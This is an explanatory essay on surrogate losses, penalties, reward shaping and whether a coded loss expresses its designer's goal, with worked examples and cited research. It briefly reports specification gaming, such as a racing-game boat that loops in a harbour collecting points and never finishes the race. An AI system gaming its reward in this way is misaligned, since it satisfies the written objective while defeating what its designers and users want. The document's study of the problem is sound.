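# Surrogate Losses, Specification Gaming and Whose Goal a Written Loss Expresses

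## What is a loss function, and in what senses could it be someone's goal?

A loss function is a formula that scores the output of a machine-learning model. Lower scores mean better outputs, and training adjusts the model to lower the score. People choose the formula, but it doesn't necessarily express what they want. Engineers often minimise formulas they care nothing about, and trained systems sometimes reach an excellent score by doing something the people who wrote the formula never wanted.

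Call the person or group who chooses the formula the designer, and call the formula itself, as coded and taken literally, the written loss.

### How training works

An engineer building a spam filter collects thousands of old messages that people have marked as spam or genuine, and turns each one into numbers. x₁ is 1 if the word "prize" appears and 0 otherwise, x₂ is 1 if the sender is in the address book and 0 otherwise, and so on. The filter multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results and a constant b to get a sum s. The formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) converts s into a probability that the message is spam. The weights and the constant are the model's parameters. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, compares parameters to knobs that change the program's behavior when turned.

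The loss determines which way the training program adjusts the parameters. A common choice is −ln p for a spam message and −ln(1 − p) for a genuine one, averaged over all the training messages. If every parameter starts at zero, then s is 0 and p is 0.5 for every message, so the loss is ln 2, about 0.69.

Gradient descent brings the charge down. For each parameter, the algorithm works out how the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly, and moves it slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. With θ for a parameter, J for the loss and ε for the size of the step (the "learning rate"), the rule is

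θ → θ − ε · ∂J/∂θ

Suppose the first message is spam, contains "prize" and comes from a stranger, and ε is 1. The weight on "prize" and the constant b each rise by 0.5. The weight on the address book doesn't change, because x₂ was 0. The sum s is now 1, p is 0.73, and the loss for this message has dropped from 0.69 to 0.31. The program repeats this over the whole collection many times, usually with a small random batch of messages at each step. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, gives a short proof that this works. To a first approximation, each step changes the loss by −ε times the square of the slope, which is never positive, so a small enough step lowers the loss wherever the slope isn't zero. The program may still settle at a local minimum when there is a lower one elsewhere.

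The engineer then tests the filter on messages held back from training, because a low loss on old mail doesn't guarantee that the filter will sort new mail well. Dive into Deep Learning's *Optimization and Deep Learning* calls the goals of optimisation and of deep learning "fundamentally different" for this reason. Its illustration plots the average loss on a finite training set and the expected loss on the whole population. The first is lowest at about 1.02 on the horizontal axis and the second at about 1.09, so perfectly minimising the training loss would not minimise the expected loss.

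In reinforcement learning, a higher score is better, whereas a lower loss is better. A system, called an agent, takes actions in an environment and receives a number called the reward as it goes, and training raises the expected total. For example, a mail assistant might receive +1 when the user leaves a message where the assistant filed it and −5 when the user drags a genuine message out of the spam folder. No formula connects the user's clicks to the weights, so the algorithm has to try actions and estimate which changes to the weights bring in more reward. A reward with its sign flipped is a loss, and "written loss" covers both.

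Researchers talk about goals more often in reinforcement learning. In their textbook on the subject, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto put forward the "reward hypothesis", which holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes comes down to maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) call this a dogma in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) notes that researchers have also long used "goal" for accomplishments such as grasping a spoon or getting to the refrigerator. These accomplishments are not themselves sums of rewards.

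*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) considers the case relevant here, where a designer has the preferences and a separate agent does the learning. In this case, the hypothesis is that there is some reward function for which the designer prefers one way of behaving to another exactly when the first's expected running total of reward eventually exceeds the second's and stays higher. Even if such a reward function exists, the one an engineer writes may be different.

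### Four claims in one sentence

The designer of the spam filter is unlikely to want a low loss for its own sake, which is one thing "the loss is the designer's goal" could mean. If training moves p from 0.9 to 0.99 on a spam message, the loss on that message falls from 0.105 to 0.010, but the message lands in the same folder as before. It would be odd for an engineer to value that drop with no thought of misfiled mail.

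More modestly, it could mean that the designer wants the number low as a means to something else. *Optimization for Training Deep Models*, a chapter from a 2015 draft of the textbook by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, describes machine learning this way. Engineers care about some measure of performance that they don't know how to influence directly, so they reduce a cost function in the hope that the measure will improve. In pure optimisation, minimising the cost is "a goal in and of itself". The engineer wants a low loss to reduce the share of misfiled messages (the target loss), and the engineer's employer may want that only to keep its customers.

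Writing down a formula can also be a way of expressing what someone wants. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) defines specification as conveying to a machine-learning system what its designers would like it to do. It separates the ideal specification (what the designer wants), the design specification (what the designer codes) and the revealed specification (what the system does). In its example, a robot should move a mug promptly and without breaking anything. The coded version might reward keeping a distance from other objects and penalise slowness or a wrong final position. That code expresses a goal, but the goal already differs from what the designer wants.

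Or the sentence could mean only that the designer has given the system a standard of success. By the written loss, a filter with a loss of 0.31 does better than one with a loss of 0.69, and this stays true even if the engineer resigns and the program runs unattended. A student who copies the same formula from a tutorial to check that some code runs has set up the same standard without wanting anything done about spam.

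These claims are easy to confuse because they usually occur together in ordinary work. An engineer who codes a loss usually wants it low for some further reason, thinks it roughly expresses what the filter is for, and judges the training run by it. But evidence against one claim isn't necessarily evidence against the others.

### The rolling ball

The question of whose goal the loss is comes up in an argument about whether artificial systems have goals at all. Reliably lowering some quantity, as a training run lowers the loss, is not enough to have a goal. A ball rolling downhill reliably lowers its potential energy, and it has no goals.

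Hanada teaches gradient descent with the example of a ball on a dark hillside, and the comparison is close. The loss is the gravitational potential, the parameters are the ball's coordinates, and the method is to let the ball roll a little, stop it, and let it roll again. The slope term in the update rule is the force on the ball.

Some writers describe a rolling ball as having a goal or as optimising. In the section *Intentions* of *The Society of Mind*, Marvin Minsky recalls that the eighteenth-century physicist d'Alembert could predict a rolling ball's motion perfectly by describing it as a device whose goal is to reduce its own energy. Minsky thought it futile to ask whether such a device "really" wants anything. *The ground of optimization* defines an optimising system as a dynamical system that evolves towards certain states, called attractors, from a range of starting points, and gives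 a ball in a valley as an example.

This tolerance makes goals very easy to attribute. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that every system with outputs can be described as if it were pursuing something. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° can be said to have the goal of setting it to 20°, and a rock can be said to have the goal of rolling down the hill, or of convincing onlookers that it is a rock. Similarly, a reward function that assigns zero to everything is consistent with any behaviour, since it makes no action worse than any other. Separating meaningful goals from meaningless ones requires an extra principle, and they consider the choice of principle arbitrary.

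One proposed principle is to count only quantities that someone specified in advance. A better version also requires the specification to affect what happens, because a physicist can write down the ball's potential energy before letting go of it, yet the ball would roll the same way if nobody had ever heard of energy. The computer, by contrast, evaluates the coded loss (or its slope) at every step of training, and a different formula would have produced a different filter. Minsky hints at this requirement when he says that, before agreeing that a system wants a tower, we should check that it contains something like a description of a tower. Unlike a hillside, a training program contains a description of the quantity it lowers.

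Formal work on goals in AI systems includes proposals similar to this repair, though none quite matches it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes a measure that can be applied to a known utility function, a formula for how good each outcome is. It measures how well the system's behaviour can be predicted by assuming that the system is optimising that function. A mouse that wanders at random through a maze scores lowest on the goal of reaching the cheese, and one that always makes the uniquely best turn scores highest. A definition by Kosoy, reported in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), gives more weight to simple utility functions than to complicated ones, so that goals contrived to fit the behaviour count for less. But both apply to the behaviour of a finished system, and neither depends on whether anybody wrote the function down.

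Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that goal-directedness can be measured objectively. One difficulty they raise is granularity, such as how to tell whether a mouse is after a particular piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger. Specifying the goal in advance helps here, because a loss written in code is exact. But that exactness also makes the loss a strange thing for a person to want, since people want less spam and the program contains an average of logarithms.

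### Whose goal did the system borrow?

Critics of the repair reply that even if the loss was specified in advance, the goal belongs to whoever specified it, and the system has it only derivatively. LaCroix (2022), in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, makes the general claim that machines, unlike humans, have no objectives of their own, so people must define objectives for them. *A Tale of Two Animats* (2017), a study of simple artificial creatures, reaches a similar conclusion on different grounds. It argues that the creatures' behaviour looks intentional to us because of something in us. To have goals of their own, the creatures would need an integrated internal structure of causes and effects, which apparently purposeful behaviour doesn't establish.

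However, if the filter's goal of a low average logarithm is only derived, as philosophers put it, from the designer's goal, then the designer must have had that goal first. The reply assumes that the designer did, but there is a case against this assumption. The premises of that case come from different literatures, and no single source sets it out in full.

1. Designers routinely optimise quantities they do not value, such as surrogate losses, which they minimise in place of the error they care about because the surrogate is easier to work with.
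2. Trained systems sometimes satisfy the written loss while their designers object to the result.
3. So the written loss is not the designers' goal.
4. So whose goal is it?

LaCroix states the first premise explicitly, calling objective functions "mere proxies" for the true objective. In his example, a designer wants a model that labels new images correctly. The designer writes a function giving the probability that the predicted label matches the true one, with a loss to measure how far off the model is, and then trains the model on a fixed set of old images. LaCroix remarks in a footnote that this approximates an approximation. Rudner and Toner add that the usual methods force designers to write down a simplified proxy for what they really want. They also support the second premise with an example of specification gaming, in which a boat in a racing game looped endlessly in a harbour to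 collect points and never finished the race.

LaCroix is writing about aligning machines with human values and takes no side in the dispute over the rolling ball. Still, his two statements together are awkward for anyone who uses the borrowed-goal reply. If people supply the machine's objective, and that objective is a proxy for a different one, then the machine has not borrowed the objective its designers hold.

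A defender can point out that proxies are often good. LaCroix himself says that when the objective function is a good proxy, optimising it means optimising the true objective, and Rudner and Toner observe that much of the field's progress has been on tasks where good-enough proxies are easy to find. But good results don't show whose goal the proxy expresses, since the same spam filter can satisfy two people who want different things.

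The step to line 3 is weak because "goal" there could have any of the four meanings. If it means something wanted for its own sake, line 1 is enough by itself. If it means something wanted as a means, line 1 doesn't support line 3, since people need not value their means. Line 2 doesn't support it either, because a designer can want a low loss as a means, get it, and find that the means has failed. If "goal" means a stated wish, regretting the result doesn't change what was wished for. King Midas, whom Rudner and Toner mention, hated what he got but had certainly asked for it. If it means a standard of success, a result can meet the standard and still disappoint everyone, as the boat's score was high by the standard its designers had coded.

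Line 4 and the borrowed-goal reply both depend on the assumption that a goal must be somebody's. Anyone who rejects this assumption must explain what the filter is failing at when its loss is high and nobody minds.

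## Why do engineers minimise losses and penalties they do not value?

The engineer building the spam filter wants few misfiled messages, but the training program minimises an average of logarithms. It does this because gradient descent follows slopes, and a count of mistakes has no useful slope.

### Counting mistakes

Let y be +1 for a spam message and −1 for a genuine one, and let f(x) be the filter's score for message x (the sum s in the earlier example). The filter treats a message as spam when the score is positive. The margin, m = y·f(x), is positive when the filter is right and grows as the score moves further to the correct side of zero. The zero-one loss is 1 when the margin is zero or negative and 0 when it is positive, so its average over a set of messages is the share of messages the filter gets wrong.

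A small change to a weight usually moves no message to the other folder. The share of mistakes then stays the same, so its slope is zero and the update rule changes no parameters. At the rare settings where a message does switch folders, the share jumps and has no slope. Searching without slopes is no easier, because minimising the share of mistakes (the zero-one loss) over a training set is NP-hard, as Mahdavi (2014) notes in *Exploiting Smoothness in Statistical Learning, Sequential Prediction, and Stochastic Optimization*. This means that nobody knows a method that is both exact and reasonably fast on every large problem.

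So engineers replace the step with a curve. The table gives three common choices and their values at three margins.

| Loss | Formula | m = −2 | m = 0.5 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-one | 1 if m ≤ 0, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − m) | 3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Logistic | ln(1 + e^(−m)) | 2.13 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| Exponential | e^(−m) | 7.39 | 0.61 | 0.14 |

The logistic loss is the spam filter's loss in different notation, since −ln p for a spam message equals ln(1 + e^(−s)). Support vector machines use the hinge loss, and AdaBoost, which combines many weak classifiers into a strong one, uses the exponential loss. All three losses slope downwards wherever the margin is negative, so gradient descent always has a direction to move in after a mistake. They are also convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on the curve never passes below it. If the score is linear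 in the parameters, every local minimum of a convex loss is also a global minimum. *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006) observes that a wide variety of classification methods rely on minimising a convex loss in place of the number of errors.

The substitution changes which results count as better. All three surrogates keep falling as the margin grows, even when the message is already in the right folder. The exponential loss is also higher for one mistake at a margin of −2 than for seven mistakes at a margin of zero, though an engineer who only counts misfiled messages would much prefer the single mistake.

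Engineers sometimes want to minimise a loss other than the zero-one loss, which treats all mistakes as equally bad. Ramaswamy and Agarwal (2014), in *Convex Calibration Dimension for Multiclass Loss Matrices*, give the example of predicting how many stars a customer will award a product, where the loss can be the distance between the predicted and true ratings. For medical diagnosis, they suggest a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and ½ for declining to answer. These targets are also hard to minimise directly, so engineers usually minimise a convex surrogate instead.

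Some tasks have no target loss to replace. An insurer may want to predict the variance of a claim, but no loss function has the variance as its minimiser. *Unifying Lower Bounds on Prediction Dimension of Consistent Convex Surrogates* (Finocchiaro, Frongillo and Waggoner, 2021) lists such tasks as one of the two main reasons for using a surrogate. One solution is to train a model to predict both the claim and its square, then compute the variance from the two predictions. Training minimises a squared error on each prediction, though the insurer may have no use for either error.

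### When does a low surrogate loss mean few mistakes?

Suppose 70% of messages of a certain kind are spam. The filter does best by giving them all a positive score. If φ is the surrogate loss as a function of the margin, a score of a has an expected loss of 0.7φ(a) + 0.3φ(−a). With the hinge loss, this has its minimum of 0.6 at a = 1. Any zero or negative score has an expected loss of at least 1, so minimising the expected hinge loss gives the right answer.

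Bartlett and colleagues call φ classification-calibrated if, for every probability of the positive class other than one half, the lowest expected loss available with a zero or wrong-signed score is strictly higher than the lowest available with any score. They prove that a convex φ is classification-calibrated exactly when it is differentiable at zero and has a negative slope there.

One half of the proof uses the slope of the expected loss at a = 0, which is (2η − 1)·φ′(0) if the probability of spam is η. When η is above one half and φ′(0) is negative, the slope is negative, so moving to a positive score lowers the loss. When η is below one half, moving to a negative score lowers it. Because the curve is convex, its lowest point must lie on the correct side of zero. All three losses meet the condition that φ′(0) is negative, since it is −1 for the hinge and exponential losses and −½ for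 the logistic loss. The hinge loss has a kink at m = 1, but this doesn't affect the result.

A kink at zero can stop a convex loss from favouring the more likely folder. Bartlett and colleagues give the example of a convex, always falling loss that equals e^(−2m) when m ≤ 0 and e^(−m) when m > 0. If 40% of messages of a certain kind are spam, the expected loss is lowest at a score of exactly zero, which doesn't favour either folder.

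They also show how much error a given surrogate loss allows. Let R(f) be the share of mistakes that f makes on the whole population and R* the lowest share that any function could achieve. R* may be above zero, because identical messages can be spam to one person and welcome to another. Let R_φ(f) and R_φ* be the corresponding figures for the surrogate. Then

ψ(R(f) − R*) ≤ R_φ(f) − R_φ*

where ψ is a function that depends on the surrogate. For a convex, calibrated φ it is ψ(θ) = φ(0) − H((1 + θ)/2), where H(η) is the lowest expected surrogate loss when the probability of spam is η. For the hinge loss, φ(0) is 1 and H(η) is twice the smaller of η and 1 − η, so ψ(θ) = θ for θ between 0 and 1 and the bound becomes

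R(f) − R* ≤ R_hinge(f) − R_hinge*

A filter whose hinge loss is within 0.02 of the lowest possible therefore has an error rate at most two percentage points above the lowest possible.

The exponential loss has a weaker guarantee. Its ψ(θ) is 1 − √(1 − θ²), so a classifier whose loss is within 0.02 of the best possible can still have an excess error of up to 20 percentage points above the lowest achievable error rate. *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses* (2024) shows that, for smooth surrogates generally, the excess error allowed near zero grows with the square root of the excess surrogate loss. Mahdavi found that smoothing the hinge loss makes optimisation easier but can make the resulting classifier worse. Engineers who choose a smooth loss often accept a weaker guarantee about classification errors in exchange for a loss that is easier to minimise.

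### Four points on a line

These guarantees compare a classifier with the best of all possible functions. But an engineer trains a model from a much smaller family, and within that family minimising a calibrated surrogate can lead to the wrong model.

Suppose the only classifiers available are sign(wx), where w is an adjustable number. Three training points have x = 1 and label +1, and a fourth has x = 10 and label −1. Any positive w classifies the first three correctly and the fourth incorrectly. Any negative w does the opposite.

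| w | Total hinge loss | Share of mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 1 in 4 |
| 0.1 | 4.7 | 1 in 4 |
| −0.1 | 3.3 | 3 in 4 |
| −1 | 6 | 3 in 4 |

The hinge loss is lowest at w = −0.1, where three of the four points are misclassified. Between −0.1 and 1, raising w by 0.1 improves each of the three margins at x = 1 by 0.1, which lowers the loss by 0.3 in total. But it also worsens the margin at x = 10 by 1, which raises the loss by 1.

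Any other calibrated convex surrogate φ fails here too. The total loss is 3φ(w) + φ(−10w), whose slope at w = 0 is 3φ′(0) − 10φ′(0) = −7φ′(0). Calibration, which makes a convex surrogate reliable over all functions, requires φ′(0) to be negative, so this slope is positive and the loss falls as w drops below zero.

This doesn't contradict the theorem. A function with f(1) = 1 and f(10) = −1 makes no mistakes and has zero hinge loss, so R* and R_hinge* are both zero on these data. At w = −0.1 the average hinge loss is 3.3/4, or 0.825, and the share of mistakes is 0.75. The bound holds, since 0.75 is at most 0.825, but it isn't much help. Calibration guarantees few mistakes when the surrogate loss approaches the lowest value that any function can reach, and no choice of w brings the loss close to that value.

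Adding a constant solves the problem by enlarging the family of classifiers slightly. The family then includes f(x) = (11 − 2x)/9, which scores 1 at x = 1 and −1 at x = 10 and makes both losses zero.

### Guarantees for the models people train

A neural network can represent far more functions than one weight can, but not all of them. Recent theory therefore looks for guarantees that hold within a given family of models, H. *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses* notes that the classical property, Bayes-consistency, gives no information about the families people typically use. *Principled Algorithms for Optimizing Generalized Metrics in Multi-Label Learning* (2026) adds that Bayes-consistency is purely asymptotic, so it gives no figure for a model that is only close to the minimum.

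The proposed replacement is an H-consistency bound, which Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, works out for many losses and families. Its general form is

R(h) − R*(H) + M(H) ≤ Γ(R_φ(h) − R_φ*(H) + M_φ(H))

Here h is a model in the family, R*(H) and R_φ*(H) are the best results within the family, and Γ is an increasing function. M, the "minimizability gap", is the lowest average loss that one model in the family can achieve minus the average loss from choosing the best model separately for each input.

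In the four-point example, w = 1 brings the hinge loss at x = 1 to zero, and w = −0.1 does the same at x = 10. No single w does both, and the lowest average hinge loss is 0.825, which is therefore the gap for the hinge loss. The gap for the zero-one loss is 0.25. At w = −0.1, the bound with Γ(t) = t again gives 0.75 ≤ 0.825. The newer theory identifies the source of the problem but does not remove it. Zhong adds that the gap depends on the family and the data distribution, and that the engineer cannot hope to estimate or minimise it.

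A similar problem arises when developers train language models to give more helpful replies. They collect pairs of replies, ask people which reply they prefer, and train the model to score the preferred one higher. The developers want to minimise the share of pairs that the model ranks wrongly, but the usual surrogate is again the logistic loss, applied to the difference between the two scores. Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, prove that for families with properties typical of neural networks, no standard surrogate of this kind has a useful consistency guarantee.

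The proof uses two replies that mean almost the same thing, so every model in the family gives them nearly equal scores. Suppose the scores never differ by more than 0.001. A model that gives every reply the same score has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.6931, and the lowest loss any model in the family can reach is about 0.6926. The model with the lowest loss ranks the pair correctly, but the model with equal scores can rank it wrongly, depending on how ties are broken. Its ranking error is then 1 instead of 0, although its surrogate loss is only about 0.0005 higher.

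The result is less alarming than it sounds, because the proof assumes data consisting entirely of one near-synonymous pair, which few people would mind seeing ranked wrongly. It rules out a guarantee for every possible dataset, but doesn't show that preference-trained models rank ordinary pairs badly. Mohri and Zhong propose requiring a gap between the two scores, with a larger gap for replies that differ more in meaning. They report a 58.5% win rate for the resulting method in head-to-head comparisons of generated text. They judged the new loss by the quality of the text because the loss's own value couldn't show whether it was an improvement.

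Engineers also use surrogates that theorists have shown to be inconsistent. Ramaswamy and Agarwal report that several widely used surrogates for problems with more than two classes are not calibrated for the zero-one loss. In *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*, Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021) study classifiers that must resist small malicious changes to their inputs. They conclude that minimising the surrogates commonly used for these classifiers is not guaranteed to reduce the errors that matter.

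*Trading Off Consistency and Dimensionality of Convex Surrogates for the Mode* (Nueve, Kimpara and colleagues, 2024) explains why engineers accept surrogates that are not always consistent. A consistent convex surrogate for n classes needs a model with at least n − 1 outputs, which can require too much computation when n is large. Placing the classes at the corners of a shape with fewer dimensions requires less. Suppose four classes are at the corners of a square and the loss is squared distance. If the true class is equally likely to be either of two opposite corners, the loss is lowest at the centre, which is equally far from all four corners. The tie-breaking rule may then select a class with zero probability. Engineers accept this risk because such cases are rare and the method saves computation. It would be hard to explain their choice by saying that they value squared distance itself.

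### Penalties and the choice of λ

Many written losses include a term that doesn't measure error at all. Suppose a model has one weight, w, and its error on the training data is (w − 2)². The engineer adds a penalty on large weights and minimises

(w − 2)² + λw²

The slope is 2(w − 2) + 2λw, which is zero at w = 2/(1 + λ). With λ = 0 the weight is 2 and the training error is zero. With λ = 0.25 the weight is 1.6, and with λ = 1 it is 1.

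Engineers can't use the written loss to choose λ. Its minimum is 4λ/(1 + λ), which is smallest when λ is zero, so someone who only wanted a low number would drop the penalty. Instead, engineers train models with several values of λ and keep the one with the lowest error on held-out data, leaving the penalty out of the comparison. If the held-out error is (w − 1.6)², they will choose λ = 0.25. The minimum of the written loss is then 0.8, although λ = 0 would have made it 0.

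This penalty is called weight decay because its slope makes each weight shrink by a fixed proportion at every step. It helps the spam filter when, for example, an unusual surname appears in only one training message and that message is spam. The logistic loss keeps falling as the weight on that surname rises, however high it goes, so without the penalty the filter would end up sending all of that family's mail to the spam folder because of one message. With the penalty, the weight stops rising once a further increase would add more to the penalty than it takes off the logistic loss.

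An engineer can believe that large weights are unlikely without wanting the weights to be small. Statisticians can interpret the penalty λw² as a prior belief of this kind, and the weight that minimises the penalised loss is then the most probable one given that belief and the data. But an engineer who picks λ by trying several values on held-out data may not hold the belief either.

### Extra terms in reinforcement learning

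Rewards also contain terms that designers don't value. One is the entropy bonus, which rewards an agent for acting unpredictably. If the agent chooses action a with probability π(a), its entropy is −Σ π(a) ln π(a). With two actions, the entropy is 0.69 when they are equally likely and 0.06 when one has a probability of 99%. The bonus discourages the agent from settling on the first action that works before trying the others.

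Suppose the mail assistant gets a reward of 1 for choosing the right folder and 0 for the wrong one, plus 0.5 times the entropy of its policy. The best policy under this written reward chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(reward/0.5), so it picks the right folder 88% of the time and misfiles the other 12%. Neither users nor the designer want those errors, so designers commonly shrink the entropy bonus during training or have the finished agent take its most probable action.

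When developers train a language model with reinforcement learning, they often subtract from the reward a penalty for moving away from an earlier version of the model. The penalty is a weight β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln(π(reply)/π_ref(reply)) over the new model's replies, where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the new and earlier versions assign to a reply. The reward usually comes from a second model that predicts human ratings, and its predictions become unreliable for text unlike the examples it learned from. The penalty keeps the new model's replies similar to those examples.

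With this penalty, the best policy gives each reply a probability proportional to π_ref(reply)·e^(reward/β). Suppose the earlier model gives two replies probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and their rewards are 0 and 1 respectively. The better-rated reply rises to only 23% if β is 1, but to above 99.9% if β is 0.1. The KL penalty is a less clear case than weight decay, because developers value some of what it preserves, such as fluent writing. But they would give up closeness to the earlier model for a model that wrote better, and they tune β by looking at the results.

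Reward shaping gives an agent hints about whether it is making progress. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, trains a simulated cleaning robot on a grid of 25 cells, only 4 of which contain dirt. A robot moving at random rarely earns anything, so it has little to learn from. Osei adds a reward for approaching the dirt or the bin, using a formula that Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999:

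F = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

Here s is the current state, s′ is the next state, and γ is the discount, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The function φ is now a "potential", which scores how promising a state is. In Osei's grid, φ is minus the distance to the next objective.

Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding F doesn't change which policy is best. When the discounted values of F are summed over an episode, each intermediate state's potential is added once and subtracted once, leaving only the discounted potential of the final state minus the potential of the starting state. The starting state is the same for every policy, and the final term vanishes if the potential is zero at the end or the episode goes on long enough. With γ = 1, a robot that steps towards the dirt and back earns +1 and then −1, so it gains nothing by pacing.

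The theorem is useful because designers want the robot to clean, not to be near dirt, and need assurance that rewarding it for being near dirt won't change what it eventually learns to do. If closeness were part of their goal, they would have no reason to want the reward's effects to cancel.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017, replaces the reward with what they call a "surrogate objective". After collecting a batch of experience, the program estimates the advantage A of each action, meaning how much better it turned out than average. Let r be the action's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the batch. The program maximises the average of

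min(r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A)

where clip limits r to the given range and ε is often 0.2. If an action has an advantage of 1, raising its probability improves the objective until r reaches 1.2. Beyond that the objective is flat. The limit is there because the batch says little about a policy very different from the one that collected it.

The program then collects a new batch and starts again with r equal to 1 for every action. The objective is then just the average advantage, which most implementations normalise to zero. A skilled agent and a poor one therefore get the same value at the start of a round, so this number can't be used to compare two finished agents, whereas a hinge loss gives some indication of how good a classifier is. Designers instead compare agents by the reward they collect or by a separate task metric.

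### Stopping before the minimum

Engineers sometimes keep the training loss from reaching its minimum. In early stopping, they test the model on held-out data during training and keep the version that does best on that data. Suppose the spam filter misfiles 3% of held-out messages after ten passes through the training data and 4% after thirty. The engineer keeps the version from the tenth pass, even if the training loss has since fallen from 0.20 to 0.05.

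How much this shows depends on what the engineer measures on the held-out data. If it is the same logistic loss, the engineer may still want that loss to be low, but on new mail rather than old. If it is the share of misfiled messages, the engineer is putting a different measure ahead of logistic loss. A few confident mistakes can raise the average logistic loss even while the number of mistakes falls.

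"Flooding", which Ishida and colleagues proposed in 2020, builds the limit into the loss. If J is the ordinary training loss and b is a small positive number, the program minimises

|J − b| + b

While the training loss J is above b, the modified loss |J − b| + b equals J and training proceeds as usual. Once J falls below b, the modified loss equals 2b − J. With b = 0.05, a training loss of 0.03 counts as 0.07. Gradient descent then pushes J back up, so J hovers around b. Ishida and colleagues chose b by performance on held-out data and found that this method often improved accuracy on test data.

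The written loss in flooding is the whole expression, and the program does try to minimise it. The designer only prevents J from reaching its minimum. But this makes it harder to treat either formula as the goal, because the designer doesn't want J as low as possible, and nobody has an independent reason to want an average logarithm to be 0.05.

### Predicting the next token

Large language models are first pretrained to predict each successive token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of text. As with the spam filter, the loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. There are tens of thousands of possible labels instead of two.

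Developers want a language model that answers questions or writes code after further training, and hardly anyone wants one for guessing the next token of existing web pages. Developers use next-token loss because it takes little compute to calculate on any text and because models with a lower loss have usually been more capable. Next-token loss is a surrogate in a looser sense than the hinge loss, because there is no agreed target loss and no theorem connecting next-token loss to one.

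A model with a lower pretraining loss can turn out worse after further training. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared versions of OLMo-1B, an open language model, pretrained on 2.3 trillion and 3 trillion tokens of text. After instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, the 3-trillion-token version did over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks. They call this effect "catastrophic overtraining". The extra text lowers the loss at the end of pretraining but makes the model more easily damaged by further training.

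Watts, Li and colleagues, in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, trace the damage from further training to the shape of the loss around the parameters where pretraining ends. If further training moves the parameters by Δ, the pretraining loss rises by roughly ½ΔᵀHΔ, where H describes how sharply the loss curves. With a single parameter, one model might have a loss of 3.40 and a curvature of 10, and another a loss of 3.42 and a curvature of 2. A shift of 0.2 raises the first model's loss to 3.60 and the second's to only 3.46, so the second model is better after the shift despite starting slightly worse.

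Watts and colleagues tested this with more than 80 pretraining runs and 3,500 fine-tuning runs on models of 20 to 150 million parameters. Some runs used AdamW, a standard training method, and others used sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which lowers the worst loss within a small distance of the current parameters instead of the loss at the parameters themselves. When they fine-tuned models on computer code until both did equally well, the pretraining loss rose by about 0.5 for the AdamW model and 0.1 for the SAM model. SAM kept its advantage among models that started fine-tuning with the same pretraining loss. Larger learning rates also gave better results after fine-tuning, even when they made the pretraining loss slightly worse.

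The experiments used small models, so they don't establish how large the effect is in the biggest ones. Watts and colleagues also still use the pretraining loss, recomputed after fine-tuning, to measure forgetting. But they reject judging a model by its loss at the end of pretraining, which is the number the program was minimising. Springer and colleagues' benchmarks are stronger evidence on this point because they don't rely on next-token loss.

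When theorists prove guarantees for surrogates, they ask whether a low surrogate loss brings a low target loss. They don't try to prove the converse, which is false. For example, an email filter that sorts every message correctly with a margin of 0.01 has a zero-one loss of 0 but a hinge loss of 0.99. If it sorted new mail equally well, the engineer would not mind the high hinge loss. Mahdavi also judges the surrogate by the original binary loss, writing that the approach fails unless the surrogate is reasonably related to it.

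## If designers can write down what they want, should they train on it?

Someone who reads the written loss as the designer's goal can explain surrogates by saying that designers often can't state what they want in a form a training program can use, so they write the closest thing they can. On this view, a designer who could write the goal down exactly would train on it, and the written loss would then be the goal.

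Researchers can test that last claim on a task where the designer's goal is a short formula that the algorithm accepts unchanged. If the translation view is right, agents trained on that formula should score at least as well on it as agents trained on anything else. In several experiments they scored worse, and in one of them they scored worse than an agent acting at random.

### Two reward functions for one agent

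In standard reinforcement learning, designers judge an agent by the same reward function it learns from. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separated these two uses while studying the rewards of animals. Natural selection favours animals that leave offspring, yet animals also find exploration and play rewarding. Singh and colleagues asked which rewards would evolve if learning agents were selected only for "fitness". They call a reward function optimal if agents that learn from it reach the highest average fitness over a range of environments.

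In one of Singh and colleagues' examples, an agent moves around a grid of 36 cells, with food in one corner and water in another. Eating works only when the agent isn't thirsty. Drinking removes thirst, which then returns with a 10% chance at each step. Fitness rises by one for every step on which the agent isn't hungry. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which gave a number to every combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, so it penalised thirst by 0.04 even though thirst isn't part of the fitness measure. Every reward function that beat the best hunger-only one also penalised thirst. A much larger penalty made the agent do worse, because it then avoided thirst at the expense of eating.

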